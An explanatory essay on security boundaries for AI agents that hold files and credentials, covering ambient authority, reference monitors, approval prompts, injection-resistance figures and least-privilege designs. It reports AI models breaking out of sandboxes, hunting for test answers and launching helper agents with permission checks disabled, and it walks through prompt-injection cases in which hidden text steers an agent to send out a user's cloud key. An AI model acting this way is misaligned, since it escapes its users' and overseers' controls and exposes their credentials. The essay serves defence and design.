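# Security boundaries for AI agents with filesystem and credential access

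## How an agent comes to hold its user's files and credentials

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading and writing files, running programs and making network requests. Programmers use agents to write and repair code, and office workers use them to sort documents and answer mail. In both jobs the agent reads text that strangers can write, such as bug reports, web pages and attachments, and uses its user's files, passwords and access tokens.

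An agent gets access to its user's files and credentials mostly by default. Operating-system designers have worked for decades on the closely related problem of letting a program do useful work without trusting it with everything its user owns. Three of their ideas often come up in discussions of agents. Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its present task needs. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and carries the right to use it. A confined namespace is a restricted view of the machine, in which the names a program can use lead only to what someone has chosen to put there. Those names can also lead an agent to a harmless substitute for a real file or service, though people dispute whether that protects anything or only limits the damage.

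### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line. The user types a request. The harness, a program on the user's machine, combines the request with standing instructions, a list of available tools and a note of the current folder. It sends the combined text, called the prompt, to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its arguments. The harness carries out any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single request can take hundreds of tool calls before the model returns a final message and the loop stops.

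In Bolin's example, the user wants a diagram added to a project's readme file. The model calls the shell tool, which runs commands, to print the file. The harness runs the command in a new process on the user's machine and adds the file's text to the prompt for the next round.

The model only outputs text. An ordinary program on the user's laptop acts on that text and handles all access to the disk. Whatever a tool reads is added to the prompt, alongside the user's request, and usually stays there for later rounds. Because the model normally runs on its provider's servers, the contents of any file the agent reads leave the laptop before the model responds to them.

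### Why the operating system lets the agent in

The operating system determines what the shell tool can reach. The kernel is the operating system's lowest layer and has full access to the hardware. Everything else runs in processes. The textbook chapter *The Kernel Abstraction* defines a process as the execution of a program with restricted rights. A process needs the kernel's permission before it can read or write the disk. The kernel records which user started each process and what privileges the process has.

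"User" here means an account rather than a person. The lecture slides in Brown University's *OS Security II* (2026) distinguish the person, the identity that represents the person inside the system, and the process running under that identity. Only processes make requests, and the kernel cannot observe the person at the keyboard or determine what that person wanted.

On Linux, each account has a number called the user ID. A process passes its user ID to any process it starts, according to the Linux manual's *credentials(7)* page. When a process tries to open a file, the kernel compares the process's user ID with that of the file's owner and, if they match, applies the owner's permissions, according to the manual's *path_resolution(7)* page. If a developer starts the harness from a terminal, and the harness runs a command that starts the project's test suite, every one of these processes has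 the developer's user ID. Developers often make a private key file readable only by its owner. That setting keeps out other accounts on the machine, but it doesn't keep out the agent, which runs under the developer's account.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* describes coding agents as running command-line tools by default "with the same permissions and entitlements as the user".

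This kind of permission is called ambient authority. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines it as authority that a program exercises but does not select. The paper's example is the Unix call that opens a file. The program supplies a name and specifies whether to read or write, but presents no key or ticket. The request succeeds or fails depending on whose account the program runs under.

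Giving a text editor access to all its user's files is tolerable because the user chooses which ones to open. In an agent, the model chooses the files after reading whatever is in the prompt. If a stranger's bug report supplies a file name, the agent can open that file just as if the developer had typed the name.

### Where the credentials lie

A credential is a secret, such as a key or token, that lets whoever holds it act as its owner. Unlike most of a user's files, which matter only for their contents, a credential gives access to other systems. Developers' machines hold many credentials, in several kinds of places.

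Cloud keys are often stored in a plain text file. The Amazon Web Services (AWS) command-line tool saves the secrets a user enters in a file named "credentials", inside a folder in the home directory. AWS documents other folders where the tool caches temporary credentials and sign-in tokens. SSH keys, which open connections to other computers and to code-hosting services, are stored in a neighbouring folder. Many projects also have their own settings file, conventionally named ".env", which contains passwords for databases and outside services. That file is usually inside the workspace, the folder the agent has been given to work in, so confining the agent to its workspace does not protect it.

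An agent can also get credentials through environment variables, which are named values that a process passes to the processes it starts. AWS lists them among the ways to supply a cloud key. If the developer's terminal has a key in one of these variables, the harness and the commands it runs normally inherit it without opening any file.

A system keychain is somewhat better. It is an encrypted store that the operating system manages, and programs have to request secrets from it instead of reading them from a file. How well it protects secrets from other programs in the same account varies by system. If a program retrieves a secret and writes it to a cache on disk, the keychain doesn't protect that copy.

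The best evidence of how many secrets developers' machines hold comes from Shai-Hulud 2, an attack in which malicious code spread through software packages that developers install and collected secrets from their machines. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), from GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for detecting leaked secrets, counted 294,842 occurrences of 33,185 unique secrets on 6,943 compromised machines. According to The Hacker News' summary of the findings, also titled *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), each live secret appeared in an average of eight places on the same machine, including settings files, command history and cached tokens, so deleting one copy achieves little.

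GitGuardian's data show that credentials are plentiful and scattered on machines where code gets built, but the data are a poor guide to how many distinct keys one developer's laptop holds. GitGuardian also reports that 44% of the machines held more than 10 secrets and 5% held over 100, but 59% of the machines were build servers. The per-machine counts must include duplicate copies, or secrets that several machines share, because the chart behind the percentages puts 405 machines above 100 secrets each. Those machines alone would hold more than 40,000 secrets, well over the 33,185 unique ones.

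What a thief can do with a credential depends on its type. Many web services use bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for them, defines a bearer token as one that anyone who possesses it can use in any way that any other holder can. The sender does not have to prove possession of a cryptographic key. The server checks that the token is valid and serves the request, much as a shop accepts a banknote without asking whose it is.

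AWS access keys and SSH keys are not bearer tokens in this sense, because a program uses the secret to sign a request or answer a challenge and never sends the secret itself. This gives little protection to a secret stored in a readable file, since anyone who copies the file can sign as the owner unless a passphrase protects the key.

Expiry makes more difference. A short-term credential stops working by itself, while a long-term key works until somebody revokes it, which often doesn't happen. Of the valid secrets GitGuardian found in public code in 2022, 64% still worked four years later.

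The kernel's control over a credential therefore ends when a process reads it. After that, the secret is a string of characters that works from any computer, and nothing on the developer's laptop can take it back.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that steers an agent against its user's interest. In the indirect form, an attacker puts the text somewhere the agent will read it while working. NVIDIA's security team treats this as the primary threat to coding agents and lists places the text can appear, including code repositories, proposed changes to a project, the project's recorded history, the instruction files that agents load when they start, and replies from outside tools. Vetting a tool does not prevent indirect injection, because a trustworthy tool can fetch untrustworthy text. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a connector to the code-hosting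 site GitHub that passes every malware check and still loads a poisoned readme file into the model's prompt.

Developers train models towards obeying the user and treating everything else as data, and the messages in a Codex prompt carry labels that rank them by priority. But the labels only influence what the model does with the text, and an agent that ignored every instruction it found while working would be useless. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that has to summarise an entry in an issue tracker, the public list where people report a project's bugs. The agent opens the entry, sees that it depends on another one, and decides to summarise both. Text written by someone other than the user has changed the agent's task in a way the user welcomes. The same thing happens whenever an agent learns how to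 use a tool from its documentation.

Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish this from an attack by where the text came from and how far it changes the task. Current agents have little reliable information about the text's origin, and a typical request leaves the extent of the change unclear. The same paper collects 11 attacks on real agent products, including some that made coding agents reveal secrets.

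In direct injection, the user submits the attacker's text as their own request. Anthropic describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked for help running it. The prompt looked like routine setup steps, but one step told the agent to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Filters that look for a conflict between the user's wishes and the agent's actions had no conflict to detect, because the instruction came from the user.

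### Attackers, mistakes and careless users

Attackers are only one source of trouble. Anthropic sorts the risks by cause, and the other two are the model and the user.

A model can do harm that nobody asked for. It may misread the situation and delete the wrong thing, or it may overreach. For example, Anthropic has seen its Claude models break out of a restricted environment to finish a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. Better models make fewer obvious errors, but they are also better at finding ways around a restriction that nobody thought to write down.

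Users approve commands they do not understand, or tell agents to skip checks that annoy them. Many agents ask for permission before a risky step, and in Anthropic's records, users approved roughly 93% of these requests.

The causes can overlap, as they did with the emailed prompt, where an attacker took advantage of a careless user. Better training helps with a model's mistakes, and clearer warnings might help a hurried user, but neither does much about an attacker who can keep trying new wordings. The kernel can't distinguish these cases, because in each one a process with the developer's user ID opens a file that the developer owns.

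Security designers often assume that an agent is compromised and will do whatever an attacker wants regardless of its training, without asking what would cause it to misbehave. The agent's blast radius is everything it could then read, change or send. Limits that hold against a compromised agent also hold against one that makes mistakes, but they do not help when users grant the access themselves.

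Anthropic treats risk as the chance of a failure combined with the damage it could do. Training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the possible damage has grown because companies keep giving agents more access. Anthropic says it is now routine for Claude to have enough access to take down an internal service, an arrangement the company would have rejected outright a year earlier.

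### A running example

A developer maintains a small web service. The code is in a project folder on a laptop, and the home directory above it holds a long-term key to the cloud account where the service runs. Anyone can file a bug report on the project's public issue tracker. The developer starts a coding agent in the project folder and asks it to fix the newest bug. The agent runs under the developer's own user account, with an ordinary network connection.

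The report describes a real bug. It also contains instructions to find the cloud key and send it to an address the attacker controls. These instructions are invisible on the web page but present in the text that the agent's tool fetches.

The agent fetches the report, and the hidden passage enters the prompt with the rest. If the injection works, the model emits a tool call to read the key file. The harness starts a process, and the kernel opens the file because the process's user ID matches the file owner's. The key is now in the prompt, and another tool call sends it out over the network. The agent then fixes the bug, and the developer, reviewing a working fix, may not notice anything wrong.

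Four assets are at stake:

- The cloud key, which the attacker can use from anywhere until someone revokes it.
- The developer's other files. The agent can read them, including SSH keys and unrelated projects, and it can also change them. Some are startup files that run automatically whenever the developer opens a terminal, so one altered line there can outlast the agent's session.
- The project, which the attacker might want to copy or to tamper with. NVIDIA points out that a poisoned settings file in a shared repository can affect everyone who later copies that repository.
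- The cloud account, with the service's data, its running machines and its bill. It is the only one of the four that is not on the laptop, and the attacker reaches it through the key.

To fix the bug, the agent needed the report, the project's code and a way to run the tests. It did not need the cloud key, which it could access only because the key belonged to the same account.

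## What counts as a security boundary

In the running example, file permissions stop other people's accounts from reading the cloud key but let the agent read it. Because the same permissions block some parties and not others, "security boundary" needs an exact definition before anyone can say whether an agent is behind one.

A security boundary separates domains of different trust, and code and data cannot cross it unless a policy allows it. A domain is a body of code and data with one level of trust, such as the kernel or everything that runs under one account. This definition draws on Microsoft, whose engineers have argued for nearly two decades about which parts of Windows qualify. In Microsoft's *PsExec, User Account Control and Security Boundaries*, Mark Russinovich described a boundary as "a wall through which code and data can't pass" unless a security policy authorises it.

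A security boundary's policy may allow many crossings. For example, a program crosses into the kernel's domain whenever it asks the kernel to open a file, and the kernel decides whether to do so. Any other way through must be a bug. Russinovich gives the example of two people's accounts on one Windows machine, where a way for one person to read the other's files without permission would be a bug in Windows or in another company's code. If the designers knowingly left a way through for compatibility or convenience, there is no boundary, even if the route is very hard to use.

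### What Microsoft promises to repair

In September 2018, Nate Warfield of the Microsoft Security Response Center announced the company's first published criteria to make clearer to researchers which Windows flaws it would fix. Under *Microsoft Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*, Microsoft asks whether a reported vulnerability violates the goal or intent of a security boundary or security feature, and whether it is severe enough. If both are true, Microsoft intends to issue a security update or guidance. Otherwise, it considers a fix for the next version of Windows, though it may make exceptions.

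Microsoft names ten security boundaries and gives each a goal. The kernel boundary, for instance, is meant to stop a process without administrator rights from accessing or tampering with the kernel's code and data. Others separate users, logon sessions, processes and virtual machines. By default, a component that Microsoft has not named is not a boundary.

Microsoft also promises to repair some security features, such as BitLocker, which encrypts the disk and is meant to keep anyone from getting at the data while the computer is off. It classes other features as defence in depth, meaning that they make attacks harder but have limits by design. It doesn't promise to repair these because it reasons that a bypass poses no direct risk unless the attacker also finds a hole in a real boundary or tricks a person. One such feature, Controlled Folder Access, protects chosen folders from apps that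 may be malicious. An agent's owner might want this protection, but Microsoft doesn't promise that it will hold. Microsoft still improves many defence-in-depth features and pays outsiders for finding holes in some of them.

Microsoft also lists things that people commonly mistake for boundaries. One is the Windows Server Container, which gives a program its own set of resources but shares the host machine's kernel. A Hyper-V isolated container can run the same program inside a virtual machine, and Microsoft counts it under the virtual machine boundary. According to Microsoft's criteria, anyone who runs software for customers who might attack one another should use Hyper-V. A program that runs in a Windows Server Container under an unprivileged account is still restricted by the ordinary Windows boundaries.

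The contrast between user accounts and User Account Control (UAC) is closer to the agent's situation. UAC is the Windows feature that asks for consent before a program gets administrator rights. Microsoft classes the user boundary as a security boundary and UAC as a defence-in-depth feature. When an administrator approves a UAC request, the newly privileged program runs in the same account as the administrator's ordinary programs. This is convenient because it can use the same files and settings, but an ordinary program can alter those files and settings, and the privileged program may later load what it altered. If the privileged program runs in a different account, the user boundary separates it from the ordinary programs.

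Like any ordinary program, a coding agent that runs in a developer's account is on the same side of the user boundary as the developer's other programs and files.

### The reference monitor

Microsoft's list records decisions about one product. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) gives a much older and more general account of what a security boundary must be like. It was written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it reports the conclusions of an expert panel. The panel worried about a "malicious user", someone with legitimate access to the machine who can run any program on it. Existing systems could not withstand such a person because their designers had expected only accidents.

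A compromised agent is in much the same position as Anderson's malicious user. It already has access to the system and can write and run programs.

Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. One can picture the list as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and entries such as "read" or "write". The mechanism has to meet three conditions:

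- It must be tamper-proof. If the programs it checks can alter it, its decisions mean nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If some program can skip the check, that program becomes part of the security machinery and has to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that the first two conditions hold.

Anderson applied these conditions to a Honeywell computer of the time and found that neither its hardware nor its operating system qualified as a reference monitor. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, which ran with the memory check switched off. The operating system was far too large to verify, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, and test teams had repeatedly broken into it, so it was not protecting itself.

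Mainstream kernels have millions of lines of code, far too many to meet the size condition. They do much better on the other two conditions, at least against ordinary programs. In the running example, the agent cannot bypass the kernel's check on the cloud key, but it passes the check because the policy lets the developer's account read the file. A perfect reference monitor would also have allowed the read. Anderson assumed that the system had reliably identified its users. The kernel does identify the account correctly, but it has no entry for the stranger who wrote the bug report the agent read.

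### A technical fact or a vendor's commitment

Since nobody can fully verify a modern kernel, users rely on its makers to fix the vulnerabilities people find. This has led to a dispute about what "boundary" means.

The security engineer Crispin Cowan thinks that, for Microsoft, a security boundary has in practice come to mean a trust boundary that the company has "robustly defended over a long period of time" (quoted in *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* on the Shostack + Friends Blog). "Trust boundary" is the looser term. In *Trust Boundaries in Software Systems*, the computer scientist John Regehr explains that one exists wherever designers trust the code, data or people on one side of an interface more than those on the other. A trust boundary can exist even if nobody has promised to defend it or built a barrier there.

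Adam Shostack, who teaches engineers to anticipate attacks, dislikes the idea that a boundary exists only when a company commits to defending it. He would prefer that companies commit to a boundary as soon as they define it, and publicly abandon it if it can't be defended. Microsoft did roughly this with User Account Control (UAC). Before release, an internal team showed that UAC couldn't be defended as a boundary. Microsoft stopped treating it as one but still shipped it, because it got software makers out of the habit of requiring administrator rights.

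Part of the disagreement is over what the word "boundary" means. Shostack observes in *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries* (Shostack + Friends Blog) that people use it for a conceptual location, for the policy that should apply there, and for the system that enforces the policy. Regehr's definition describes the location. Anderson's conditions apply to the enforcing system, and Microsoft promises to repair that system when it fails to carry out the policy.

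A more practical objection is that attackers bypass a mechanism whether or not its vendor calls it a security boundary, and the harm to victims is the same. Microsoft never called User Account Control (UAC) a boundary, but security researcher James Forshaw reports in Google Project Zero's *Windows Administrator Protection* that malware regularly uses known UAC bypasses. A public collection lists 81 techniques, and some bypasses still work on the latest version of Windows 11.

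A mechanism that isn't a security boundary can still protect users in practice. Russinovich recommended a restricted mode for running risky programs on Windows XP even though he knew ways out of it, because so few people used the mode that malware authors had not bothered to write an escape. In *Malware Isolation and Security Boundaries*, Russinovich (2007) made the same point about other companies' browser sandboxes, which he thought were secure because few people used them. Windows could not rely on obscurity, because all malware authors write for Windows. A sandbox for a little-known agent might be protected in the same way until the agent becomes popular.

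The objection holds for any single attack, but the label does affect how long a known hole stays open. Forshaw knew of one weakness in UAC for years but never reported it, because Microsoft would not have treated it as a security bug. Microsoft then built a replacement, Administrator Protection, which runs privileged programs in a separate hidden account. It intended to defend this replacement as a security boundary. Forshaw found nine ways around it, some of them old UAC problems, and Microsoft fixed them all. Another bypass that turned up in 2026 was listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities with a severity of 7.8 out of 10 (INCIBE, *CVE-2026-42829*, 2026).

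The commitment depended on a change of design, however, because Microsoft could hardly have promised to defend UAC while privileged and ordinary programs shared an account. The change also led to a compatibility problem, and Microsoft switched Administrator Protection off in December 2025 while it dealt with the problem.

Microsoft's products for agents show the same range of commitments. In *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), Microsoft described a workspace in which an agent gets its own account, and promised to defend the underlying boundaries according to the servicing criteria. *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a toolkit that offers several levels of containment, from restrictions on a single process to separate sessions under distinct accounts. The early preview came with a warning, quoted in *Microsoft eXecution Container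 (MXC)*, that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". Microsoft removed the warning in October 2026, but that does not amount to naming a boundary and promising to repair it.

The sensible course is to settle the technical question first, and then treat a vendor's promise as evidence about upkeep.

### Four questions to ask of any protection

Each goal on Microsoft's list names something to protect and someone to protect it from. Anderson's conditions add the mechanism and its resistance to interference. Together they give four questions:

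- Which asset does the measure protect?
- Against which attacker?
- What enforces it?
- Could the confined party change the enforcer, or avoid it?

A measure can be a security boundary against one attacker and not another. Microsoft defends the Windows kernel against ordinary processes but not against administrators, who can switch off security features and remove updates anyway. Similarly, the file permissions on the developer's cloud key are a boundary against other ordinary accounts on the laptop, which cannot alter the kernel that enforces them, but not against an agent running in the developer's own account.

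### Human approval

When an agent asks its user for approval before a risky step, the asset is whatever the proposed action could affect, and the attacker is anyone who has steered the agent. The harness enforces the pause while the user decides whether to allow the action.

Approval prompts are a weak safeguard because they depend on a person's attention. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at first let the model read files freely but asked the user for approval before it wrote to a file, ran a command or used the network. Within weeks, Anthropic noticed approval fatigue, meaning that the more requests people saw, the less attention they gave each one.

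The 93% approval rate in Anthropic's records doesn't measure how often users make mistakes, because most of what an uncompromised agent proposes is harmless and a careful user might approve just as much of it. But someone who has been approving requests all morning is less likely to notice a rare harmful one. Experienced users auto-approve actions about twice as often as new users, though they also interrupt the agent more often when it goes off course. Office workers have a harder time because many can't read the commands they would have to judge.

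The agent can also influence the decision, since it writes the command that the person reads. Forshaw notes a related weakness in Windows consent prompts, which name a program but don't necessarily reveal what will happen once it has administrator rights. A prompt also can't protect against a risky step that happens before it appears. Anthropic received three reports of flaws in Claude Code that let a project's code run before the user had agreed to trust its folder, violating Anderson's requirement that the check always take place.

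Sometimes an agent can bypass a permission check entirely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes very rare cases in which the model launched helper agents with permission checks disabled. It was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. If the checks had been tamper-proof, the agent could not have reached a setting that disabled them.

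In Claude Code's "auto mode", which is now the default, Anthropic uses a second model to handle many approvals. It blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands, but it misses roughly 17% of overeager actions, where the agent exceeds what the user wanted. Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer of defence in depth inside a sandbox, not a substitute for it.

### The model's own resistance

Developers also train models to ignore injected instructions. This training fails the last of the four questions as a security boundary, because the model would be enforcing restrictions on itself. Anyone who assumes the agent is compromised is already assuming that the training failed, but it is still useful to know how often it fails.

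In May 2026, Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and about 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. The test came from Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems. Repetition alone could account for the rise, because 100 independent attempts with a 0.1% chance each would succeed at least once about 9.5% of the time.

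Models released since then do better on some tests. Gray Swan has built a newer benchmark from attacks submitted to public competitions (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The organisers included staff from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, and British and American government institutes. On this benchmark, attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time on one attempt and 1.0% of the time within 15. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time against the best model from another company and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others. In about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs, a safety filter passed the work to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, but the attack success rate was about equally low whichever model answered.

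OpenAI's results show a similar pattern. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 3.77% of attacks hidden in material the agent was processing.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the most favourable result, which is that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's product safeguards in place. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of what attackers do, zero out of 129 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, and attackers don't choose at random. Anderson made a similar point in 1972 about teams that tested computers by trying to break in. A team that got in had found a flaw, but if it failed, the system's security was still unknown.

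An attacker that learns gets very different results than a fixed list of attacks does. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios using earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts per scenario against newer models. Anthropic reports the results with and without probes, detectors that check incoming material for injected instructions. All three models below had extended reasoning on.

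| Model | Attempts that succeeded, without probes | Scenarios broken, without probes | Attempts that succeeded, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 beat Opus 5 on the competition benchmark but did worse on this test, so no single number measures a model's resistance. Anthropic points out that the test favours the attacker. Real attackers usually don't know the exact task in advance and risk detection with each attempt, but they can attack many people at once. Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden instructions that goes to a thousand inboxes and reaches every agent that summarises one. If the 0.1% rate held there, the attacker could expect about one success.

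None of these tests covers the kind of direct injection used in Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, where the emailed prompt worked in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic thinks a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same. Only limits outside the model would have stopped the attack, such as blocking the outgoing connection or keeping the credentials file out of the agent's reach.

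### Why the weaker layers are still useful

Neither approval nor training is a boundary, but both reduce how often an attack reaches one. Boundaries have flaws too, and fewer attacks mean fewer chances for an attacker to find a flaw that nobody has discovered yet. During external testing of Mythos 5.1, the model exploited a flaw in its sandbox and read files outside it, an incident Anthropic rated as low severity. In the coding tests, adding probes cut successful attacks against Fable 5.1 by more than three-quarters.

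The weaker layers can also catch harm that a boundary permits. A sandbox that lets the agent edit the project allows sabotage as well as repairs, but a person or a second model might tell them apart. Where no boundary is available, the weaker layers are the only protection. Russinovich defended UAC on similar grounds, arguing that it was better than no sandbox at all.

Combining such layers adds more protection if they fail separately. Anthropic's probes check the model's inputs and its auto-mode classifier checks the model's actions, so an attacker who hides text in a web page has to get past both. Anthropic's model-level defences all failed against the emailed prompt because they all relied on the user's intent.

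## Least privilege for an agent whose needs change with each task

In the running example, the agent could read the cloud key even though it did not need the key to fix the bug. This access violates the principle of least privilege. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) states that every program and every user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Following this principle limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse.

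Fail-safe defaults, a companion principle in the same paper, means starting with no access and listing what to permit. An omission from that list causes a refusal that somebody soon notices, whereas an omission from a list of prohibitions leaves access open and may go unnoticed.

### How operating systems apply the principle

The oldest method is to run programs under separate accounts. A web server with its own account can't read a developer's private files, even if an attacker takes it over. Android gives each app its own account and private storage, so apps can't read each other's data by default. An app needs a separate permission to use shared resources such as the user's location.

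File permissions are usually discretionary: a file's owner can change who has access to it. Under mandatory access control, an administrator labels programs and files and writes rules about the labels, and the kernel applies those rules whatever the file's owner has allowed. SELinux, which is part of the Linux kernel, works this way.

All of these methods require someone to work out in advance what a program needs. As Christodorescu and colleagues point out, an Android developer builds an app for a fixed set of tasks, picks its permissions from a list and shows them to the user at installation. Other people can analyse the app's code to check whether it needs those permissions.

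An agent has no fixed code to analyse, only a request in ordinary language. In Christodorescu and colleagues' example, a user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. The only access the agent needs on the site is to open that issue and write in the comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, which requires only reading the page. The agent's permissions should change, but its prompt now contains text from the issue page, some of which a stranger may have written. Clearing the prompt before working out the new permissions would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

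Saltzer and Schroeder called this problem "the dynamics of use", meaning how people and programs set and change permissions. They considered it at least as important as stating the permissions, and thought much of the complexity came from programs that request changes while running.

### Four premises

The case for least privilege as a protection against compromised agents rests on four premises:

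1. Each task has a minimal set of permissions.
2. Someone can state that set before the agent starts.
3. A mechanism can hold the agent to it.
4. What the agent can still do is harmless.

In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a privilege escalation attack as any action an agent takes outside the minimal set that the user's request requires. They call this set "oracle-defined" and concede that it is often unknown in advance.

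The bug fix may have more than one such set of permissions. If the project's tests depend on a package that is missing from the laptop, the agent needs the network to download it, unless the developer installs it first. If the bug appears only when the service connects to the cloud, the agent may need some cloud access after all. Researchers can at least test a proposed set. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a method that runs a coding task with all the permissions a project's rules request, then reruns it with individual permissions removed to see whether the agent can still finish.

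Tight permissions can also make agents less successful and more expensive to run. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested 12 coding agents on command-line tasks under increasingly strict limits on credentials, network connections, file changes and administrator rights. Under the strictest policy, success rates fell by up to 18.3 percentage points and costs rose by up to 167.3%. That policy made some tasks impossible, so the researchers had to check separately which ones were still solvable. Blocked agents tended to continue until they ran out of time or produced a wrong solution, so a user might not realise that a missing permission had caused the failure.

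Listing the permissions a task needs before it starts is harder still. "Fix the newest bug" names no file or network address, because those details are in the bug report. For requests like this, such as an instruction to read a file and do what it says, *Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes that the agent look up the details first and then submit a more specific task for authorisation. In the running example, the agent would have to read the attacker's text before anyone set its permissions.

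Even when a request is self-contained, it is difficult to predict which permissions it needs. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, used 600 office tasks from an invented company, each labelled with the permissions it needed out of a possible 15. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the rest, alongside Claude Haiku 4.5, which was given only six examples. The small model granted at least one unnecessary permission on 23% of tasks and withheld a necessary one on 21%. For Haiku, the figures were 42% and 11%. Before the experiments, Noyan set a standard for deployment: a system should withhold necessary permissions on fewer than 10% of tasks and reach a precision of at least 0.90. No setting of either model met it. Noyan also warns that if an attacker alters the task description, the classifier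 will grant whatever permissions the altered version appears to need.

Enforcement is the most secure of the four premises, provided that something other than the model enforces the limits. The kernel can refuse to open the key file regardless of what the model outputs. But as *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) puts it, "a prompt is a request, not an enforcement mechanism", so the model can ignore an instruction to ask first.

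It is hard to find a level at which the rules make sense. The kernel controls access to files and connections but has no information about issue 745, while a rule about individual mouse clicks would be meaningless. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, which checks a browser agent's web requests because these show what a series of clicks does. Coding agents pose a different problem because a shell tool can start any program. Permission to use it therefore allows nearly anything the account can do, unless the operating system also restricts the programs it starts. A check on commands may also miss a file edit that has the same effect as a command. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) reports that outside testers of Claude Code's auto mode found that its classifier did not examine 36.8% of actions.

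Most useful tasks require permissions that an agent could also use to do harm. Fixing a bug, for example, requires permission to edit the project, which also allows sabotage. If the tests need an unrestricted network connection, the agent could also send the source code to an attacker.

Ji and colleagues show how a permission that a task requires can still cause harm. They tested CaMeL, a defence in which a model plans the agent's steps before it sees any untrusted text. A homeowner asked a smart-home agent to give a daughter access to the front door, using an ID in a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and then grant access. But an attacker had added text to the message that supplied a different ID, and the agent let the attacker in. The agent could not have done the task without permission both to read the message and to grant access.

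Saltzer and Schroeder claimed only that least privilege limits damage, and that holds for agents too. An agent confined to the project folder can still harm the project, but it can't read the SSH keys or the cloud key in the home directory.

### Leases that depend on who said what

The smart-home attack worked because a stranger's text supplied the ID. Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, built a system called IntentCap around this kind of problem. It treats an action as a form with several fields, and allows only one kind of source to fill each field:

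- The user's request supplies the goal, the chosen files, the permitted destinations and any approvals.
- Workflow instructions, such as a manual for the task, supply the procedure.
- A tool's description supplies the format for calling it and the scope of its credentials.
- Files, web pages and tool results supply only data.

Suppose a user selects two PDF files and asks the agent to save their tables as spreadsheets and open one issue in a named code repository. Text from the PDFs may go into the spreadsheets and the body of the issue, but it may not determine which repository gets the issue.

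IntentCap labels each input by where it came from and takes the user's maximum authority from structured parts of the request, such as selected files and named destinations. A model then proposes a lease, a short-lived permission for one operation with particular arguments, a budget and an expiry. Deterministic code checks that every field comes from the right source and that the lease is no broader than the user's authority. If hidden text in a PDF leads the model to propose a repository the user didn't name, the check fails. The lease for the correct repository expires after one issue. IntentCap also turns accepted leases into operating-system rules on files, programs and network connections, so it doesn't rely on checking tool calls alone.

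Zheng and colleagues tested the checker by replaying recorded events from four public benchmarks. It accepted no unsafe action among 3,746 security-sensitive events, and its leases covered all 3,813 harmless actions in a separate test. In a more informative experiment, the checker treated all four sources as equally trusted and wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused, or 94%. Merging only runtime data with tool descriptions still led to wrong acceptances in 43% of cases.

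These results show that the source rules matter, but a replay is a much easier test than a live attack. Zheng and colleagues have not yet measured how often complete attacks succeed, how much delay the checks add, or what happens when an attacker targets the labelling.

In the running example, IntentCap should stop the agent from sending the key to the attacker, because the developer never named the attacker's address. It would also block a download from a package server the developer had not named. The emailed prompt from Anthropic's exercise is a harder case, because IntentCap treats a user's messages as the user's intent. The prototype refuses to take destinations or approvals from documents a user pastes in, but this only helps if the labeller can tell that someone else wrote the text.

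### Hiding dangerous tools until they are needed

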